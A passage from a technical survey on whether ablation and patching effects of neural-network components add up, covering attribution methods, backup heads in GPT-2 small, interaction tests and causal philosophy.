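|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
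| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Most of these heads have a large synergistic part, so restoring each one alone shows much less than it can contribute alongside others. The three name movers differ a great deal, and L10H0 is almost entirely synergistic. L9H6 has a large "redundant" part, but this comes from contexts in which the head does harm. Its smallest gain is −1.214, whereas a replaceable head's would be near zero, as in the OR circuit. So a large "redundant" part does not always mean that another head can do the same job.

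Aghilar and colleagues conclude that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 are nearly invisible to ordinary patching. But they measure a head's effect alone by restoring it while the other nine heads are ablated. In single-head tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, L4H11 ranked seventh of all heads by noising and L9H9 ranked first by denoising.

The split also depends on which components are in the set. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the gain from restoring L8H6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017 and its synergistic part rose from 1.35 to 2.57. Pairs of S-inhibition heads went from mostly synergistic to nearly balanced between synergy (0.148) and redundancy (0.158). Each of the 26 heads has about 33.5 million contexts, too many to test exhaustively, and an incomplete search may miss the worst context and overstate the unique part. As with the pair scores, one unusual combination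 can determine the smallest or largest gain.

### Fitting a sum to random ablations

Researchers can ablate many random sets of components and fit a sum of component scores to the results, instead of deriving additive scores from a formula. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these linear approximations as a third family of component attribution, alongside perturbation and gradient methods.

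Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed such a method, COAR (component attribution via regression). For each image they fit

predicted output = b + Σ w_i, summed over the components left in place

The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The weight w_i estimates what component i adds, and ordinary linear regression finds the weights that best match the ablation results. Shah and colleagues tested three image classifiers:

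| Model | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then ablated new random sets of components and correlated the predicted outputs with the real ones. On all three models and at every ablation fraction tested, COAR's predictions had a higher average correlation than those from neuron conductance, two other gradient methods, and removing one component at a time. They note that a good linear fit isn't guaranteed, since the components interact in highly nonlinear ways. They also used the scores to choose which components to ablate in order to correct individual errors or make a model forget a whole class.

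The fitted weights need not sum to the total even when the correlation is high, because correlation ignores any constant offset or scale factor and regression does not require an exact sum. The weights also depend on how many components we remove at a time. To see this in the four circuits with three components, we can remove each component independently with a probability of 50% or 10% and fit a sum to the results in each case.

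| Circuit | Shapley value | Fitted weight, 50% removed | Fitted weight, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| OR | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| AND | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Majority | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Each weight is the component's average effect over the contexts that the sampling produces. At 10%, nearly all contexts are close to the intact network, so each weight approaches the effect of removing that component alone. The three weights sum to 0.03 in the OR circuit and 2.43 in the AND circuit, although the total is 1 in both. A fitted sum can therefore predict the effects of typical ablations of the sampled size very well and still mispredict the effect of removing every component.

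COAR needs a separate regression for every example. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this in a related problem, scoring the sources in a language model's input. Its method uses a small number of random ablations to learn, just once, how to turn the attention weights of individual heads into scores that predict ablation effects on new examples.

### Errors from using a single gradient

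Patching every component separately takes one run each. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For noising, the estimate is

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the score in the clean run

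This method uses the slope at one end of the line, while integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole line. In the example d = a + b − ab, the slope for each input is 0 at a = b = 1, so both estimates are 0. At the baseline, both slopes are 1, so the estimates sum to 2. These estimates are correct for removing or adding one input, but they need not sum to the total, which is 1 here.

The estimated effects of patching each head in a layer sum to the estimated effect of patching the layer's whole attention output, because the same gradient multiplies every change. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way. Even within a layer, the sum may be far from the real effect of patching the whole attention output. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with real patching for head outputs but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where patches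 make larger changes.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which the estimate misses important components. One is saturation. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and its attention score for one is 10 higher than for the other, so that position gets 99.995% of the attention. A patch that makes the scores equal cuts this to 50%. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.045 percentage points, about a thousandth of the real change.

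The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, so the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low. Self-repair makes components especially prone to this error because later layers offset much of their direct effect.

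The improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each problem. For saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For cancellation, it makes a separate estimate with the gradient blocked through each layer in turn, then averages the absolute values of these estimates. This helps avoid overlooking a component, but it discards the signs that an exact sum needs. Kramár and colleagues use the scores only to decide which components to actually patch.

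They also tested a method that patches random sets of components. It estimates each component's effect as the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. The estimate is unbiased if components don't interact. Under a simple model of interaction, it has a small bias that grows with the share of components patched.

The error can be large even in methods designed to conserve the total. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces ordinary gradients with rules meant to pass the output's full score back through the layers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used it to score the edits that a trained module makes to a model's activations, then ablated those edits. The median rank correlation between scores and ablation effects was 0.18 in a Gemma model and 0.16 in a DeepSeek model, lower than with integrated gradients.

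## Tests that tell interaction from spread and noise

An exact-sum method divides the remainder among the components. To find out where the remainder comes from, researchers have to measure it, and two extra measurements already split it into three parts. Let L be the components on a researcher's list, and A all the components in the study. E(A) is the effect of ablating everything in A at once, and Σ_L and Σ_A are sums of single effects. Then

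total − Σ_L = [total − E(A)] + [E(A) − Σ_A] + [Σ_A − Σ_L]

Suppose the total effect is 10 and ablating all the measured components together has an effect of 7. Their single effects sum to 5, of which the listed components contribute 4. The gap between 10 and 4 then consists of 3 from computation outside the measured components, 2 from interaction or compensation among them, and 1 from measured components that are not on the list. This breakdown holds for any network, but noise or a badly chosen output scale can attribute part of the gap to the wrong source. The steps below check for that and then examine the interaction or compensation in more detail.

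### Fix the output scale

The first section gave an example in which effects that add up in logits leave a remainder in probability. The sign of that remainder depends on the model's starting logit difference. The table shows how far the probability falls after removing two components that each add 2 to the logit difference. It compares two models with two possible answers, one starting at a logit difference of 4 and the other at 0.

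| Scale | Sum, starting at 4 | Joint, starting at 4 | Sum, starting at 0 | Joint, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of the right answer (points) | 20.2 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 48.2 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 2.87 | 3.33 |

When effects are measured as changes in probability, the remainder is +28 percentage points in the first model and −28 in the second. A researcher using this measure would conclude there was an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other, although the two components do the same thing in both models.

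Loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, and it rises faster as the logit difference falls. If removing either of two components lowers the logit difference, and these drops add, removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. A joint increase smaller than the sum needs another explanation.

KL divergence has a similar problem because it grows with the square of a small change in the logits. If two components each shift the logits in the same way by the same small amount, their joint KL is four times either one's KL, and so twice the sum of the two. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, correct for this when they study pairs of components in Pythia-1B. Before comparing joint with single ablations, they subtract the KL that would result if the logits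 responded linearly to both components, so the remainder is zero when the response is linear.

Using the logit difference from the start is simpler. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* points out that this is the log-odds between the two answers. Changes to other tokens' logits therefore don't affect it, though the final normalisation step still does.

### Compare joint and summed effects on the same prompts

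The joint ablation and all the single ablations should use the same prompts, and the remainder should have its own confidence interval. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, did this for a language model that can run some of its layers twice. They resampled their 1,800 documents 2,000 times, each time recalculating the joint effect, the single effects and the ratio between them. For one set of three layers, the 95% interval of the joint effect extended about 3% either side of the estimate. The ratio's interval was half as wide, from 1.00 to 1.03, presumably because documents that make one effect large tend to make the others large too.

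Dividing the interaction by the sum of the separate effects gives an unstable ratio when that sum is close to zero, so the difference between the joint effect and the sum is a safer measure. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) warn in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* that the largest ratio in their study came from dividing an interaction of 0.122 by a sum of 0.180.

Single effects may also sum to nearly zero because large effects of opposite sign cancel. To check, researchers can add up the absolute sizes of the single effects. If the joint effect exceeds this total, such cancellation does not explain the remainder.

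### Ablate in both directions

Comparing noising with denoising helps to distinguish interaction from an incomplete list of components. If all effects add and the list omits many small ones, the sum of the listed effects falls short of the total by the same amount in both directions. If the components interact as in the OR and AND circuits, the sum falls short of the total in one direction and exceeds it in the other.

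In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen changed how often two symbols occurred in a prompt and measured how Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words changed. They then patched whole sets of heads by copying the heads' average outputs from high-count prompts into low-count ones, and the reverse. On a scale where 1 means that patching reproduces the whole effect, one set of 12 heads scored 0.77 in one direction and 0.75 in the other. For all four orderings of the symbols, the scores in the two directions agreed to within about 0.05. This suggests that the sets interact little with the rest of the network on this task, but the score does not distinguish overshooting from undershooting, so similar scores could come from different effects.

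### Repeat with matched random sets

Any large enough disturbance can produce a remainder, so a researcher needs to know how large a remainder other components would leave. The comparison sets should match the original in three respects:

- size, because more components have more possible interactions
- depth, because early components have more later layers that can respond
- damage, because interaction grows faster than the disturbance that causes it

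If the matched sets leave a similar remainder, it probably reflects how the model reacts to disturbance in general.

Many studies match only some of these. Li, Khargonekar and Shen compared their chosen sets of heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The chosen sets removed 66% to 92% of the effect, while the random sets removed 2% to 7%. This difference in damage shows that the chosen heads matter, but it would make the comparison a poor test of whether their effects add. Shreyas and colleagues drew random MLP neurons from all layers and matched only the number of neurons.

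### Ablate groups, then pairs

Ablating components in groups shows where to look for an interaction before anyone measures individual pairs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the name movers and backup name movers of the indirect object task, separately and together. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Remainder |
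|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the effects nearly add up. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than the whole remainder. A researcher who tested only the name movers, or only the backups, would have concluded that the heads act independently. The next step is to measure the 24 pairs with one head in each group.

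Gong and colleagues found a random set of heads roughly additive, but that set matched these heads only in size, and they do not report how much damage it caused. If it caused little, it would look additive anyway.

### Freeze normalisation, then later components

Freezing parts of the later computation at their intact values shows which part produces the remainder. The researcher first records the normalisation divisors in the intact run and reuses them in every ablated run. If the remainder disappears, normalisation caused it. Otherwise, the researcher also holds later heads or MLPs at their intact outputs, one group at a time. Once all later outputs and the final divisor are fixed, only direct effects are left and they must add up to the total, so the researcher learns the source of the remainder from which group makes it disappear.

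In the indirect object task, the three name movers had a combined direct effect of 2.52, yet removing them lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. The direct effects of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and those of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so about half of the compensation from heads came from outside the known backups. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the backups' 1.11 gain, presumably because other components responded in their place. The drop from freezing a group is therefore not an exact measure of its share of the compensation. Freezing eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, but the drop varied widely from one set of prompts to another.

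### What the outcomes indicate

The table lists the main outcomes, assuming the components help the answer. The third column gives other explanations that each result does not rule out.

| Outcome | Most likely source | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder in probability or loss, none in the logit difference | Output scale | Changes to tokens other than the two answers |
| Confidence interval of the remainder includes zero | Noise, or no interaction | Interactions of opposite sign that cancel |
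| Joint and summed effects agree for all measured components, but the list falls short | Many small contributions | Cancelling interactions |
| Ablating all measured components costs less than the total | Computation outside them | Unmeasured parts that respond to the ablation |
| Joint above sum in noising, below it in denoising | Components that can replace one another | A later component that stops erasing |
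| Joint below sum in noising, above it in denoising | Serial dependence | Saturation |
| Matched random sets leave the same remainder | A general reaction to disturbance | Redundancy throughout the model |
| Remainder disappears when later components are fixed | Compensation if it was positive, serial dependence if it was negative | Later components that react to unnatural inputs |

Compensation also produces a positive cross-interaction. A researcher can distinguish compensation from two heads working side by side by recording the later head's output with and without the earlier head. If that output stays the same, the interaction arises in whatever receives both heads' signals.

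Spread and interaction can also occur together. A hundred small heads may have a large joint effect partly because their contributions add and partly because the remaining heads compensate when only one is ablated. The sum of the individual effects measures the first part, and the difference between the joint effect and that sum measures the second, but only if the individual estimates are accurate enough to sum. Cumulative ablation curves do not separate the two parts.

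### Conditional co-ablation

The group test requires researchers to know which heads might be backups. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find them. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and measures every other head u twice, once with S present and once with S removed:

effect of u with S present = logits of the intact model − logits with u removed

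effect of u with S removed = logits with S removed − logits with S and u removed

score(u) = size of the second effect − size of the first

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the logit difference. If both answers have probability one half and removing S increases a head's effect on the logit difference from 0.2 to 1, the size of the effect grows from 0.01 to 0.25, so the score is 0.24. Unlike a joint KL, the score is zero whenever removing S leaves the head's effect unchanged.

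Squaring discards the direction of an effect. In the earlier noising experiments, the backup head L11H2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A measure of only the size of its effect on the logit difference would count this as a decrease, even though the sign reversed.

#### Why the intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of an intact network cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their example has a primary signal q, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. All three are 1 in the intact network and 0 when removed, and the output is

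q + (1 − q) × b

This is the OR circuit again, with an unconnected component beside it.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| b alone | 1 |
| n alone | 1 |
| q alone | 1 |
| q and b | 0 |
| q and n | 1 |

In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged. The output's slope with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero, and its slope with respect to n is also zero. Any score calculated only from a component's own activation, slope and ablation effect is therefore the same for b and n. After q is removed, removing b lowers the output by 1, while removing n still has no effect.

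The proof does not cover every measurement made without removing the primary set. For example, if we corrupt the whole circuit and restore b alone, the output rises from 0 to 1, so denoising detects the backup. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which four of the eight backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising. The proof also leaves out comparisons between components, such as whether two heads tend to be active together.

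A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect when S is removed equals the sum of every interaction term in the subset expansion that contains the head and at least one member of S. With three name movers in S, these are three pair terms, three triple terms and one term for all four heads. The method measures their sum without measuring them separately. Scoring the 141 candidate heads took 283 ablated runs per prompt, compared with 567 to measure all the pairs.

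#### Results on the indirect object task

Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The AUC is 0.5 for chance-level ranking and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | State of the network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one head | Intact | 0.603 |
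| AtP\*, the best intact attribution method tested | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing one head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Change in AtP\* | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |

The improvement comes from comparing the network before and after the removal. Measuring only after the removal gives 0.758, because that ranking still includes heads that were already important. The comparison works almost as well with gradient estimates as with real ablations. Adding up only the pair terms gives 0.927, so most of the signal is pairwise.

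The last row shows that an intact network can contain strong evidence about backups. Part of that evidence is depth, since all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. When only heads in those layers are compared, the co-activity score falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation stays at 0.909.

A high AUC also allows many errors at the top of the list when only eight of 141 candidates count as correct. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. The other four may be false positives or unidentified backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the known backups, so the selected heads contribute to the repair.

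The way Wang and colleagues chose the backups could favour any method that ablates the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose five likely backups using only attention patterns and direct effects in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on these, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

This study has the strictest matched controls in the group. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it kept the 16 closest to the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and average depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC on new prompts was about 0.40, so the method found the backups only when the name movers were removed. Freezing the normalisation divisors raised the AUC for the name movers from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, which rules out normalisation as the main cause of that growth.

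#### Other models and the choice of primary set

Conditional co-ablation showed less of an advantage on eight other models from six families. These models had no known backups to look for, so Gong and colleagues took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each of several methods to select ten more heads. They then removed all 14 and measured how much worse the model predicted repeated text. Across the eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing random ones.

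Averaged over the families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads. The figure was 6.86 for AtP\*, which uses only the intact model. Taking the next strongest induction heads gave 3.75, but did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. This experiment tests whether a method finds heads whose removal along with the primary set causes a lot of damage. A head can meet that test without being a backup, so the experiment does not measure how well conditional co-ablation finds backups, which is what it was designed to do.

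The researcher also has to supply the primary set, S. On the indirect object task, the method still reaches an AUC of 0.94 when S is incomplete and contains only one name mover. Adding heads from outside the circuit does more harm, lowering the AUC to 0.92 with one such head and to 0.74 with four. The method can therefore extend a partly correct explanation, but the researcher has to find the first part of the circuit another way.

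### Joint effects above the sum

The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B show how much the relation between joint and single effects can change during training. Ji and colleagues gave the model nested brackets to complete and measured the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They zero-ablated the eight heads separately and together at many points in training.

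| Training step | Sum of single effects | Sum of absolute single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 2.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| 143,000 (end) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

At step 32,000, about a fifth of the way through training, removing all eight heads together had an effect about 36 times the sum of their individual effects. Cancellation between helpful and harmful heads does not explain the gap, because the joint effect is also six times the sum of the absolute individual effects. The softmax does not explain it either, because the effects are measured as logit differences, which are computed before the softmax. The pattern fits heads that can stand in for one another.

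By the end of training, the single effects nearly added up to the joint effect. The intact model's score was almost the same at both points, 3.55 and 3.54. The group's joint effect had fallen by almost half, but a researcher who tested heads one at a time would conclude that the group had become much more important late in training.

Zero ablation also removes the heads' average output, so it is less certain what the heads share. At the end of training, Ji and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with the average for each position, using another set of prompts. The joint effect was only 0.14, compared with 1.78 for zero ablation on the same prompts. Most of the zero-ablation effect at that point therefore came from losing a nearly constant signal. If the same was true at step 32,000, later layers may have been able to function with an eighth of that signal missing, but not with all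 of it missing. Repeating the earlier measurement with average outputs would test this, and freezing later components would show whether any of them compensated.

### Joint effects below the sum

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Accordion, a 24-layer language model that can run each of layers 7 to 18 twice in a row. They removed what a layer's second pass adds to the residual stream and kept the first pass unchanged. The table gives the rise in loss in thousandths of a nat per token.

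| Second passes removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| Layers 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| Layers 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| Layers 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Layers 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| Layers 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| Layers 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
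| Layers 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

For the adjacent layers, the confidence intervals of all four ratios are far below 100%. The softmax is probably not the cause, because its curvature pushes the joint loss above the sum if the removals make the same tokens less likely.

Serial dependence could produce such a shortfall, but a pure AND gate does not fit layers 10 to 12. If each second pass prepares the input of the next, removing one already disrupts the others, so removing them all adds little. In a pure AND gate, removing all of them would have the same effect as removing any one. However, the effect of removing layer 10's second pass alone is 7.28, while the effect of removing all three is only 3.61. The second passes of layers 11 and 12 must therefore do net harm once layer 10's is gone.

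Training may explain some of this. The model was trained on only five paths, which repeat the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the twelve layers. Removing the second passes of layers 16 to 18 together leaves one of these paths, but removing only the second pass of layer 17 leaves an untrained one. The single-layer effects may therefore include the effect of using an untrained path. However, removing the second passes of layers 13 to 15 also leaves an untrained path, and that set has the lowest ratio.

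Distance between layers does not fully explain the results either. The joint effect of layers 10 and 11 is 47% of the sum of their separate effects, but for layers 9 and 10, which are also adjacent, it is 97%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of distance. They also say that establishing compensation would require measuring how later layers respond, not just the ratio.

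Shreyas and colleagues are less cautious about a similar shortfall in AlphaMed-8B, a language model trained on medical questions. They ablated a set of attention heads and a set of MLP neurons that had strongly influenced exam answers. Ablating the heads alone lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 5.557, and ablating the neurons alone lowered it by 2.071, a sum of 7.628. Ablating both together lowered it by 5.822. They interpret the difference of −1.806 as redundancy between heads and neurons, as the study of a gene-activity model did with its triples of features.

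The same objection applies to both studies. When components can replace one another, removing them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The numbers here fit serial dependence better. Suppose the heads contribute 3.751 by other routes and also drive 1.806 of the neurons' contribution of 2.071. Removing the heads then has an effect of 3.751 + 1.806 = 5.557, and removing both sets has an effect of 3.751 + 2.071 = 5.822, exactly as measured.

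Saturation would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and its input is 2. If two ablations each lower the input by 2, either one alone lowers the output by 2, to zero. Both together also lower it by 2, although the separate effects sum to 4. A floor on the final margin is less likely in AlphaMed-8B. In another experiment, a drop of 3.2 was 11.6% of the model's intact margin, so that margin is about 28, far more than the joint ablation removed.

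If the heads come before the neurons, one more run could distinguish the two explanations by ablating the heads while holding the neurons at their activations from the intact model. If the neurons depend on the heads (serial dependence), the damage from removing the heads should fall from 5.56 to about 3.75. If the two sets work in parallel and something after them saturates, the damage should stay near 5.56. The original measurement also needs repeating, because Shreyas and colleagues made it only once per model and report no estimate of its variability.

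## Whether additive causal decomposition is sound

A list of component effects can support three different claims:

- the effects add up exactly to the total
- they add up closely enough for a stated purpose
- each effect is the component's own causal contribution

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's weights as one long vector and want to split it into parts that sum to the whole. They describe a decomposition that does this without explaining how the network works. It consists of unrelated networks of the same shape, each specialised in one of the tasks the original can do, plus a last part equal to the original minus all the others. These parts sum exactly to the original, and on each task a single part gives the right output, but they need not have anything to do with how the original works.

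Exact addition is weak evidence on its own that a decomposition is sound, because exact-sum methods and error nodes guarantee that the effects add up in any network. Ablation effects are not guaranteed to add up and rarely do so exactly in trained language models, so adding them can be justified only as an approximation.

### Additivity as a local approximation

Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough change, and in a linear function the effects of separate changes add. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a version of this for parts of a single activation. They take the difference between a model's residual stream on two inputs, split it into parts at right angles to one another, and patch in each part alone. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, the separate effects sum to the effect of patching the whole difference, however the researcher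 chose the parts. From the second-order term in their proof, the remainder for two parts v₁ and v₂ is

remainder ≈ v₁ᵀ H v₂

H is the Hessian of the later computation, evaluated halfway between the two activations. This remainder has the same form as INT, so it also shrinks faster than the separate effects as the two inputs become more similar.

Residual networks seemed to offer a further reason to expect additivity. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed single layers from trained image classifiers. Removing one layer from a residual network usually did little harm, while removing one from VGG, an older design without bypass routes, reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose gradually as they removed more layers. They described a network of n blocks as a collection of 2ⁿ paths, because a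 signal can go through each block or around it.

Separate paths add exactly only if the blocks are linear. With two blocks, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

To get four separate paths, we have to split the last term, f₂(x + f₁(x)), into f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)). If x and f₁(x) are both 1 and f₂ squares its input, the last term is 4, but the two pieces sum to 2.

Small single-layer effects do not establish additivity either, because layers that can replace one another also have small effects when removed alone. GPT-2 small's later MLP layers seem to replace one another this way in the indirect object task. Later evidence on coupling is mixed. In the Accordion model from the previous section, the separate effects of removing second passes nearly added up to the total effect for sets of three spaced layers, but not for sets of three adjacent ones. An engineer deciding which second passes to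 skip could safely add the effects for the spaced layers, but doing so for the adjacent layers would overstate the damage by a factor of three to six or more.

Anyone making the second claim therefore needs to state which interventions it covers and how much error is acceptable. COAR's fitted sums meet such a standard when a small random share of an image classifier's components is removed, but not necessarily when most of them are removed.

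### Interaction as a finding about mechanism

If the effects don't add, Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise interpreting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. They cite a study of infection with the bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol was harmful for younger people and protective for older ones. A single average effect of alcohol would hide that reversal. Similarly, a single number can't describe the effect of the negative name mover L10H7, because that effect reverses when the name movers are removed.

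Some interactions, however, depend only on the scale of the output. In the toy network M × B, the interaction disappears if we measure the logarithm of the score, because log(M × B) = log M + log B. No change of scale removes the interaction in the OR circuit, because removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged on any scale, while removing both changes it. A sign reversal on a single prompt also survives any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. These two kinds of interaction are better evidence about mechanism than interactions that a logarithm would remove.

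Even then, a researcher may not be able to interpret an interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread across many components, unlike in the indirect object circuit, the interactions between them mix several relationships.

### Causes that make no difference

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a component contributed to the output if the output would have been different without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis and applies the standard objections against it to interpretability research.

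Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. Removing only one throw would not save the bottle, so neither throw makes a difference by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, but the bottle would have broken without it.

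In Mueller's network example of overdetermination, either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, removing one hardly changes the third, so a search that removes one neuron at a time misses both. Mueller treats backup heads as preemption and says that ablation finds the active component but not its backup, which is true only when the backup is partial. If the backup compensates fully, removing the active component does not change the output, and removing components one at a time misses both.

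Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expects that the effects of multiple causes will often add. The first-layer heads of Pythia-1B are now a possible example, because partway through training their joint effect far exceeded the sum of their separate effects. However, these effects were measured with zero ablation, so it is still unclear whether the heads show overdetermination.

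Mueller argues that missing even a few components can matter, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the account. These puzzles concern yes-or-no causes, and they still arise for network effects, which come in degrees, because researchers usually use a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit. The threshold makes membership a yes-or-no question.

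#### Holding the backups fixed

In *Actual Causality* (2016), Joseph Halpern handles preemption by holding some facts fixed. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some chosen set of other variables kept their actual values. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's can hit it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

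Freezing later components applies the same idea to a network. The table uses Gong and colleagues' results for the drop in logit difference after removing GPT-2 small's three name movers.

| Held at intact values | Loss from removing the name movers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 |
| The eight known backup heads | 0.85 |
| All other components and the normalisation divisor | 2.52 |

The name movers count as a cause of the answer because removing them makes a large difference under at least one choice of frozen components. Halpern's definition helps decide whether they are a cause, but not which of the three numbers is their own contribution. When the two throws are simultaneous, the cause under this definition is both throws together, and each throw is part of it, so again neither has a separate contribution.

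Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, does assign amounts, but lets some of them belong to groups. The causal power of a set of variables is the largest change in the average outcome that setting them can produce. Take an OR gate whose inputs are each on with probability p. Setting one input matters only when the other is off, so each input alone has a power of 1 − p. Both together have a power of 1. Jansma's method splits that 1 as follows:

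| Part | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to either input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Synergistic | p | 0.1 | 0.9 |

These parts are never negative and always sum to the total. But none of the OR gate's power belongs to one input alone, and whether that power is mostly redundant or mostly synergistic depends on how often the inputs are on. The number of possible parts also grows from 4 for two variables to 166 for four.

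#### Causes that matter only along the way

Causal dependence is also not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

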